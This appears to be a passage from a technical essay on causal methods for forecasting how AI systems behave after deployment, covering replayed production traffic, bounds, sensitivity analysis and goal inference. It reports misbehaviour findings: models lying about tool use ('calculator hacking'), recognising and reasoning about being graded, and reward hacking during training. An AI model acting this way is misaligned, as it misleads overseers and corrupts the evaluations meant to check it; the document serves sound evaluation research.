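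### Ratings from the wrong people

An evaluator may have the right outputs but ratings from people unlike those whose judgments it wants to estimate. A company might want to know how safe its chatbot's answers seem to older patients, but have ratings only from young crowdworkers, many of whom skip disturbing conversations. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for both problems with the help of "persona ratings", which are scores from a language model that rates each answer in the role of a particular kind of person.

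They train a predictor of human ratings, μ, which uses the persona rating as one of its inputs. Their estimate is

(average of μ over target cases) + (average over source cases of α·(human rating − μ)).

The weight α is zero if the rater gave no rating. Otherwise, it is the ratio of target to source probability, divided by the probability that the rater completed the rating.

In an invented example, 80% of conversations in the target deployment are sensitive, compared with 50% in the source sample, and raters skip half of the sensitive ones. People judge 60% of sensitive answers safe and 90% of the others. The predictor overestimates the figure for sensitive answers at 75% and is right about the rest, so its average for the target is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78%. Rated sensitive cases make up a quarter of the source sample and have a weight of (0.8/0.5)/0.5 = 3.2, so the correction is 0.25 ×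 3.2 × (−15) = −12 points. The corrected estimate is 66%, which is the true figure. The raw average of the human ratings would have been 80%, and a company could easily have taken its closeness to the predictor's 78% as confirmation, although both are far too high.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on one fully synthetic dataset and two built from real conversations. The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, averaged over many levels of bias and persona quality. RePPI is an existing method that combines human and machine ratings but assumes that whether a rating is missing has nothing to do with the rater or the content.

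| Share of intervals containing the truth | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, ratio estimated in two parts | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, ratio estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ only in how the analyst estimates α. The analyst can fit one model for the change in population and another for the chance of a rating, then divide, but this gives unstable weights when the inputs are text. Estimating the ratio directly avoids the division and works much better on DICES.

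Even the best method fell short of 95% on DICES, and the tests were easier than real use would be. The "human" ratings in the PRISM data came from GPT-5, and the researchers produced most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the true ratings. When they used real language models as judges on DICES, the best correlation with human ratings was only 0.43, though the method still clearly outperformed RePPI. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. This is Hotz and colleagues' first condition, and age, race and education may not be enough to satisfy it.

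### Replaying production traffic

A developer can avoid much of the reweighting by testing on requests that users really sent. OpenAI described an early version in late 2025, and a fuller study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, followed in June 2026. The researchers took conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model's deployment, then applied the same grading to real traffic after release.

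The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the production results, although they had updated the method after the release. They compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

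The replay did less well against a simpler baseline, which forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replay was more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20 categories, and the preregistered test gave no evidence that it was better overall. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8. A forecast of no change is hard to improve on when two releases behave alike, but it can't predict a new problem.

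#### Where the errors came from

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Comparing the two replays shows the effect of the older conversations, and comparing the second with production shows the effect of differences between the test software and the live system.

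In the transport formula, relying on old conversations makes the shares, P*(x), wrong, and faulty software makes the rates within each group wrong. The rates were the bigger problem. With perfect software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because repairing software is easier than predicting what users will ask. But GPT-5.4 and its predecessor served similar users with similar features, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy after a large change in what a model can do.

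Agents are harder to test because their replies depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the researchers instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. A second model, asked to pick the real session out of a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the first model worked without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers had tuned the imitation against versions of that judge, so a different judge might do better.

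#### Tests that look like tests

Replayed traffic also looks like ordinary use. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. In it, "metagaming" means reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

| Measure of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the session a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
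| Written reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector in the first row separates tests from real use so well that there must be almost no overlap between them. Reweighting a traditional test suite with weights like those in *Text-Transport* therefore could not turn it into a sample of deployment.

#### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't see private conversations, but they can use public ones to predict how often a model will misbehave in production. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through five OpenAI models. Their predictions were typically within a factor of three of the production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of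 misbehaviour connected with agents as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats and few uses of tools, so it overlaps little with how agents are used.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). They are unsure whether this means that everyday failures predict dangerous ones or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures.

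Neither study provides much information about very rare events. A failure needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. The replay also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't capture how users change their behaviour once they have the new model.

### Deployments that change their users

Robert Lucas made the general objection in 1976. Economists had forecast the results of new policies from estimates of how people responded to past ones, but those responses depend on what people expect the government to do. For example, higher inflation had gone with lower unemployment in past data. If a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would change their expectations, and the old relation could disappear.

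Suppose the routing company retires the small model and sends everything to the large one. With half of the requests hard, the company forecasts that the completion rate will rise from 79.25% to 82.5%. Customers notice the improvement and start sending harder work, until 80% of requests are hard. The completion rate is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%, more than 4 points below where it started, even though the large model's rate is 17 points higher than the small one's would have been on the same requests. The estimates for easy and hard requests were right, and the transport formula would have worked with the correct shares, but nobody could have observed those shares before launch.

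The completion rates within each group are likely to survive the change because they depend mainly on the models, but the mix of requests depends on users' expectations, so an evaluator needs to forecast it separately. A gradual rollout helps if the company assigns whole customers, not single requests, to the new system and waits long enough for them to adapt. During the rollout, the company still can't observe reactions that occur only once everyone has the new system, such as competitors changing their products.

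#### Predictions that alter what they predict

A forecast can change the conditions it is meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. The distribution of the data depends on the model in use, so when a developer retrains on new data, the new model can shift the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved.

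In the router example, whether repeated forecasts converge depends on how strongly users respond to them. Suppose the company publishes a forecast of its completion rate, and the share of hard requests rises by 2 points for each point the forecast is above 79.25%. Publishing the first forecast, 82.5%, brings in enough hard requests to lower the rate to about 80.9%. If the company publishes that figure next, the rate becomes 81.7%, and further rounds converge on 81.4%, the only forecast that comes true when published. If the share of hard requests rises by 5 points instead of 2, the completion rate goes from 78.4% to 83.5% to 77.2%, and the swings keep growing.

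When a system warns of a failure and staff prevent it, the prediction comes out false, as intended. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) study such warnings in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* and define two estimands. The deployment effect is the change in the average outcome from switching the system on. The retraining effect is the change from replacing one version of the predictor with another.

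Suppose the company uses only the small model, which fails on 50% of hard requests and 10% of easy ones. A new warning system flags hard requests, and staff who handle the flagged cases reduce failures among them to 5%. The overall failure rate drops from 30% to 7.5%, a deployment effect of −22.5 points. The company then retrains the system's predictor on the new records, in which hard requests fail only 5% of the time. The retrained predictor no longer flags them, so staff stop stepping in and the failure rate returns to 30%. The retraining effect is +22.5 points, even though the retrained predictor fitted its data perfectly.

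Boeken and colleagues prove that records from before launch can't determine the deployment effect without a randomised trial of the system or further assumptions. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) also stress, in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that an accurate predictor need not improve outcomes when an institution acts on its scores. Boeken and colleagues propose measuring the variables through which the system has its whole effect on the outcome, both with and without the system. In the example, this variable is whether staff step in. Old records may already show that hard requests fail 5% of the time when staff handle them. A short pilot then only has to measure how often staff respond to a warning, so it needn't wait for final outcomes. If they respond to 60% of warnings, hard requests will fail 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23% of the time and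 the overall failure rate will be 16.5%. This relies on warnings affecting failures only through staff, and on staff being as effective with flagged requests as they were before.

### Trials with human users

To measure what people can do with a model's help, evaluators have to randomise people, in trials often called human uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for these trials, drawn largely from medicine, economics and psychology. Several address problems that are rare in drug trials. The control group may secretly use a chatbot, and the company may update the model during the trial, so researchers should monitor use and fix the model version. The proposed significance threshold for new causal claims is 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

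Researchers should treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks, setting and model. They should state which configurations they mean their claim to cover and what further evidence would justify extending it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was completing a set of tasks that together represent a virology workflow. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

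Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A simple 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points for the difference and from roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio, so the result is compatible with the models nearly tripling the success rate. If the models had doubled it, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), and a pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but only weak evidence about whether they give a moderate one.

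The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Reweighting could adjust for a population with more students or fewer people who had used chatbots, if the trial recorded those features and included enough of each group. But a newer model is a different treatment, which the transport formula can't adjust for. Users also change as they gain experience with AI. The internet-only result may carry over better than the effect because it doesn't depend on a particular chatbot's capabilities, although ordinary search now returns AI-written answers too. A regulator who wants to know what a 2026 model adds therefore needs a new trial.

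### Joining findings from separate studies

New trials are slow, so people try to use benchmarks instead. They argue that a model scores well on biology questions, that knowledge of biology helps in a laboratory, and that the model will therefore help novices there. Reynolds cautions more generally that good evidence for each step of an argument does not guarantee good evidence for the whole. The conclusion of one study has to be the premise of the next.

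Reynolds's main example is legal research. A benchmark may show that a model can answer questions about texts it has been given. A law firm may separately show that memos are reliable when a model drafts them with a search tool and a lawyer reviews them. Both studies concern "legal reasoning", but the firm tested a whole working procedure rather than a model alone. The firm's result would support its practice without the benchmark, so the benchmark adds nothing to it. To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of one study with the start of the next on the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

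The biology argument fails the same comparison. The benchmark tests a model's answers, while the trial tests how novices carry out physical tasks after reading them. Benchmark scores could still be informative about uplift. If several trials with different models showed that the scores predicted the size of the effect on novices, we could use that relation to estimate the effect of the next model, provided the relation held for that model too.

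Interpretability research has a similar problem. If researchers disable part of a model and it refuses less often, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not establish that the part is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new ways of getting round its safeguards. They cite earlier findings that edits to a model's stored facts can revert when someone rephrases the question, and that probes fail under distribution shift. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half used wording that could imply more than the evidence supported. That share depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

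Joshi and colleagues suggest that transport theory could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. This is an open research question because the formula requires knowing which features change the size of the effect. For the router, difficulty was the only one. For an edit to a model's activations, researchers don't yet have a list of the prompt features that matter. Until they do, they can measure the edit's effect separately on several kinds of prompt and check how well the results predict its effect on a kind they held back.

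## What can be said when the effect is not identified

Sometimes none of these designs is available. For example, a company may have no budget for an experiment, and its routing logs may omit both the difficulty of each request and the router's probabilities. The logs then rule out some effects but are consistent with many others. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single one.

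Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. The analyst starts with what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports the range of possible effects after each step. The range may narrow to a single number, but that isn't the goal. Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that the aim is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

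### Bounds on the effect of the large model

Suppose the logs record only which model answered each request and whether it completed it. The large model answered half of the requests and completed 72.5% of them, so its known successes make up 36.25% of all traffic. If it had been given the other half, it could have completed anywhere from none to all of those requests, so its completion rate on the full traffic lies between 36.25% and 86.25%. The same calculation gives 43% to 93% for the small model. The effect of using the large model instead of the small one therefore lies between 36.25 − 93 = −56.75 points and 86.25 − 43 = +43.25 points.

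In general, if a share p of requests received condition a and the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

p·E[Y | A = a] ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ p·E[Y | A = a] + 1 − p.

With two conditions, the range for the effect is always 100 points wide, half the width of the −100 to +100 range that was possible before seeing the data. The range always includes zero, so the data alone can't establish which model is better. With 2,000 requests, each end of the range has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −58.6 to +45.1. Unlimited data would trim less than 2 points from each end of that interval.

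The table shows how much each added assumption narrows the range.

| Added to the logs (invented) | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −56.75 | +43.25 |
| The router sends harder requests to the large model | −13.5 | +43.25 |
| The large model never does worse on the same request | 0 | +43.25 |
| Random outages of the large model | −33.75 | +16.25 |
| Random outages, and harder requests go to the large model | +2.5 | +16.25 |
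| Random outages, and the large model never does worse | +9.25 | +16.25 |

With the random outages, we can estimate the small model's average on all requests at 70%, where before we could only place it between 43% and 93%. We still have no data on how the large model handles requests that the router normally gives to the small one, so the range for the effect is 50 points wide. An outage that moved only some of the large model's requests would narrow the range less, unless those requests were chosen at random. If a capacity shortage moved a tenth of them and nobody knew how the system chose which to move, the range would still be 95 points wide.

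The data can also show that an instrument's assumptions are false. Based on the logs from normal periods, the small model's average completion rate is between 43% and 93%. If it completed only 40% of requests during outages, which is below that range, the company would know that outages change something besides which model answers.

#### Assumptions about responses and routing

The assumption in the last row, which Manski called monotone treatment response, means that nobody is worse off with the treatment. This is false for most pairs of language models. If the two models' results on a hard request are unrelated, then on 15% of hard requests the large model fails where the small one would have succeeded. But the bound requires only that the large model would do at least as well on average on the requests the small one now handles. If it might do up to 5 points worse on those requests, the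 lower limit falls from 9.25 to 6.75.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes an alternative assumption, monotone treatment selection, which restricts how units come to receive a condition. For the router, it means that the requests now sent to the large model would succeed no more often on average than the others, whichever model answered them. Combined with the outages, this gives a range entirely above zero without assuming that the large model is ever better. The outages also allow a partial test of the assumption, because they imply that the small model completes 54% of the requests normally sent to the large model, compared with 86% of its own. The company can't run the same test for the large model because it never sees that model answer requests normally sent to the small one.

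The range in every row contains the true effect, 12.5 points, but this is guaranteed only because every assumption in the table is true, on average, in the invented system. A false assumption can produce a narrow range that excludes the true effect, and the error could not be detected from the range's width.

#### Small changes and several options

The range is wider the further the proposed change goes beyond what the company has already observed. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) applies the same worst-case reasoning to logs in which the old policy never took some of the actions that a new policy would take. Only the cases where the new policy would take those actions widen the range. Suppose a router never sends easy requests to the large model, and the company considers sending it easy requests that make up 4% of traffic. The logs then narrow the resulting completion rate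 to a range 4 percentage points wide.

A range can also rule out options without showing which is best. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) defines a treatment as possibly optimal if its highest possible average is at least as great as every treatment's lowest possible average. With outages alone, both models could still be optimal. A third model whose average could be no higher than 60% would be ruled out, because the small model is known to complete 70%.

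### Sensitivity analysis

Manski's approach starts with no assumptions and adds them, whereas sensitivity analysis starts with enough assumptions to give a single estimate. It is then used to calculate how badly one of them, usually unconfoundedness, would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

A simple version considers one unrecorded yes-or-no feature, U. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published an analysis of this kind in 1983. Let δ be the share of the large model's requests that have the feature minus the share of the small model's requests that have it. Let γ be the change in the completion rate that the feature causes, whichever model answers. If U is the only confounder, then

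raw difference = true effect + γ·δ.

The manager sees a raw difference of −13.5 points, but the true effect would be zero if a feature of the requests had γ·δ = −13.5. If the feature is 20 percentage points more common among the large model's requests, it would have to lower completion by 67.5 points, which seems implausible. If it is 80 points more common, it would only have to lower completion by about 17 points.

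Difficulty far exceeds that threshold. Hard requests are 80 points more common at the large model, and being hard lowers completion by 25 points there and by 40 at the small model. Using the average of 32.5 gives the bias of −26 points found earlier. (A single average for γ gives the exact answer here because each model received half of the requests.)

The likely strength of an unrecorded feature can't be calculated this way, so analysts often use a recorded feature as a benchmark, which can mislead. Suppose the company logs length, and 80% of hard requests and 20% of easy ones are long. Adjusting for length changes the estimate from −13.5 to −9.1 points. Another confounder would have to shift the estimate about twice as far to bring it to zero, and the manager might judge that unlikely. In fact, the remaining bias is nearly five times the part that adjusting for length removed, because length,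 though easy to record, was a poor guide to what the router was responding to.

Sensitivity analysis is most persuasive when only an implausibly strong confounder could explain the result. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the suggestion that some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. If smoking itself had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait. Few comparisons between AI models show a ninefold difference, so weaker confounders could explain most of them. Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis and partial identification as research opportunities for preference data, where people's ratings may be missing for reasons related to the ratings themselves.

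### When an agent must have learned a causal model

So far the unknown has been an average outcome, but an evaluator may instead want to predict an agent's choice. That choice depends on the agent's goal and on what it has learned about its environment. If the agent has learned how the environment works, the evaluator can at least work out how it would act if it competently pursued a given goal.

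*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which adapts well to a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model here is a graph of which variables influence which, with the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The paper measures adaptation by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in the set, its policies determine a causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has no regret, its policies determine the model exactly. The paper also proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

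The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent predicts whether the small model will complete a request and scores 1 for a correct prediction. The evaluator tells the agent that a share p of requests will be easy and the rest will certainly fail. The small model completes 90% of easy requests, so "complete" is the best prediction when 0.9p is more than 0.5, or p is above 55.6%. An evaluator who doesn't know the 90% can vary p, find where the agent's prediction switches, and calculate 0.5/0.556 = 0.9. An agent allowed a regret of 5 points could switch anywhere between 52.8% and 58.3%, so the inferred rate would be between 86% and 95%.

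The theorem requires several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the environment in ways that affect its utility. Predicting and classifying satisfy this condition, while editing files or moving a robot generally does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that some shifts call for a different policy.
- The agent has low regret under all "local interventions" and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. The set covers every relevant variable, including those the agent can't see.
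- The evaluator knows the utility function, and the environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable has no influence on expected utility.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced shift is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

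This result is of limited use for forecasting, because an evaluator who had confirmed low regret under all those shifts would already know how the agent behaves under them. Richens and Everitt caution that an agent can't learn the causal model if its training data don't identify that model, so a model trained on a fixed dataset may still suffer from causal confusion. They expect an agent that has low regret under fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't specify which part.

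A follow-up covers agents whose actions do change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals in an environment they can observe fully. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its policy determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

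√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 when P = 0.5. When P = 0.01, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability being estimated. A competent agent therefore needn't have learned much about rare events, which include many of the accidents that safety evaluators care about. For agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities, even from an optimal policy.

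### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Evaluators usually watch an agent in one environment and want to predict its choices in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much they can conclude. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility using an internal causal model, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. The evaluators see the contexts, decisions and utilities in that environment. Many internal models fit those records, and the evaluators can rule out a decision in the new environment only if it is inferior to some alternative under all of them.

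Let the shift fix a variable Z at the value z, and let c be the context in which the agent chooses. Utility Y lies between 0 and 1, and the subscripts show which decision was taken. The observer can rule out decision b if and only if some other decision a satisfies

E_a[Y | c, z]·P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) − (E_b[Y | c, z]·P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) > 0.

The first term is the lowest utility the agent could expect from a, and the second is the highest it could expect from b. Without a context, both denominators equal 1, and the terms become the two ends of Manski's range, with P(z) in place of the share of requests p.

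#### The medical example

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Z indicates which of two blood-pressure levels a patient has, and 40% of patients in training have Z = 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

The other 60% of patients might respond differently once the drug changes their blood pressure, so the system could expect a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training data equally well. With the drug, the success rates for treatments 1 and 0 are 80% and 20% in one model, and 40% and 80% in the other. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose, even though treatment 1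 looks like the obvious choice.

The conclusion would change if Z = 1 were more common in training. Suppose a share q of patients have Z = 1 and the success rates among them stay the same. The worst-case success rate for treatment 1 is q, and the best-case rate for treatment 0 is 0.5q + 1 − q. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 once q exceeds two-thirds. More generally, an observer can predict the choice if the new condition was already common in training and one option was clearly better under it.

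#### When the bounds are too wide

The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, under different assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about training; the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
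| The same, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown cause raises the share with Z = 1 to 90% | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Something about Z changes, but nobody knows how | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Bellot and colleagues found the values in the second row by random sampling, which can miss the extremes. The exact figures are −0.6 and −0.9. The last row follows from a general theorem. If the observer knows only that something about a variable will change, no amount of past behaviour narrows down the agent's preferences.

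Specific contexts cause a similar problem. Suppose 90% of training cases had Z = 1, and the observer asks about a context that occurred in 1% of them. Even if decision a had always succeeded there and decision b had always failed, the left side of the condition would be about −0.83, because the shift might bring other cases into that context, and these could outnumber the ones already observed. A particular long prompt to a language model is a far rarer context. An observer who knows that the shift can't affect the context can conclude more. Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds, as can data from several environments.

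### Goals that look the same in training

The medical example mostly took the system's goal as known and left its beliefs open. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal, as a reward function, from behaviour in a known environment. It also has an identification problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour unless the analyst assumes something about how an agent chooses among equally good actions. Joar Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work for this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

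*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes exactly what ambiguity remains for several kinds of agent. One kind chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. Two reward functions give such an agent the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. In effect, the agent gets a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. This doesn't change the agent's policy in any environment, so an evaluator can ignore it when forecasting. Redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. A shift can change how likely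 each result is, and the averages may then differ.

For example, suppose an agent clears disk space and can either delete a file or ask its user first. In training, 10% of the files are important. The table shows two invented reward functions that both give 0.5 for asking.

| Average reward for deleting (invented) | 10% important | 30% important |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any deletion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 for deleting junk, −8 for an important file | 1.0 | −1.0 |

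Under both rewards, the agent makes the same choices in training and makes the worse choice equally often, so no amount of training behaviour would distinguish them. When the share of important files rises to 30% and the agent knows it, an agent with the first reward keeps deleting, while one with the second starts to ask. A test with a larger share of important files would therefore distinguish the two rewards, provided the agent didn't behave differently because it recognised the test.

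#### Reporting a distribution over objectives

An auditor can report how plausible each candidate reward function is instead of choosing one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Alignment Auditor* on small and medium-sized language models that they had trained to write less toxic text. They had used a known toxicity classifier for the training, so they could check their answer. They paired each trained model's output with its output for the same prompt before this training, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of numerical features of the text. They then used Bayesian updating to get a probability distribution over the weights, and this distribution narrowed over five rounds of data.

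The inferred rewards were tested by using them to train the original model. Training on the reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model wrote repetitive and broken text that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did. This is good evidence that the later rewards work on similar prompts, but it doesn't show that they would agree with the classifier after a distribution shift, when rewards that fit the original data equally well can differ.

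Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but their approximation can exaggerate the narrowing because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always appear together, so the data reveal only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data provide 100 units of evidence about the sum, the correct variance of each weight is still about 0.5, but the approximation gives about 0.01. An auditor would wrongly believe that both weights were known precisely, and would misjudge any deployment in which one feature appeared without the other.

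Their method also flags unfamiliar inputs, because the inferred reward is more uncertain for inputs farther from the training data (correlation 0.989). Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, since the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. The flag can still be a useful warning to test further.

### Whether wide bounds help a decision-maker

Critics say that a range from −57 to +43 points doesn't help someone who has to choose a model this week. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that in 1953 the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers, then abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The textbook also describes assumption-free bounds on a treatment effect as often of little practical interest, and *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*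 (2022) treats them as a starting point for the same reason.

Defenders of bounds reply that a narrower range requires more assumptions. If the data are consistent with any effect from −57 to +43, an analyst who reports a single figure has chosen it by assumption. The manager who trusted the raw figure of −13.5 assumed that the router ignored difficulty, and got the sign of the effect wrong. Molinari cites a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

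The reply is right about where precision comes from, but it doesn't help the manager decide. Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. If the large model is worth its price only when it adds at least 5 points, a range from 9.25 to 16.25 is enough to show that it is worth it. If it has to add at least 12, the manager can't tell from this range, because the true effect could be above or below 12.

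A range that relies on few assumptions can be enough to make a decision when even its best case is unacceptable. In the earlier invented example of human review, lenient reviewers approved 900 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions, and 90 of those caused harm. If the company removed the reviewers and the agent proposed the same actions, between 9% and 19% would cause harm, depending on how many of the 100 blocked actions were harmful. A company that tolerates no more than 5% can decide to keep its reviewers without knowing that number.

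When the range of possible effects includes zero, a decision-maker can still limit the possible loss. If outages are the only extra information, the effect lies between −33.75 and +16.25 points. Compared with the better choice, sending every request to the large model could lose up to 33.75 points, and sending every request to the small one could lose up to 16.25. Sending a random 32.5% of requests to the large model limits the loss to about 11 points, whichever model is better. This split follows the minimax-regret rule, which Manski has applied to treatment choice. Because the split is random, it is also an experiment, so the company would soon have an estimate of the effect and could stop dividing requests to limit its loss.

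For agents, the assumptions that would narrow the range are harder to defend. An evaluator can often argue from a router's design that it sends harder requests to the large model. But there is usually no comparable argument that an agent pursues the utility its developers recorded rather than something that coincided with it in training. An evaluator whose forecast depends on this assumption should state it and also give the range without it. If that range includes unacceptable conduct, the evaluator needs to observe the agent under the new conditions, in a setting where a bad choice does no harm.
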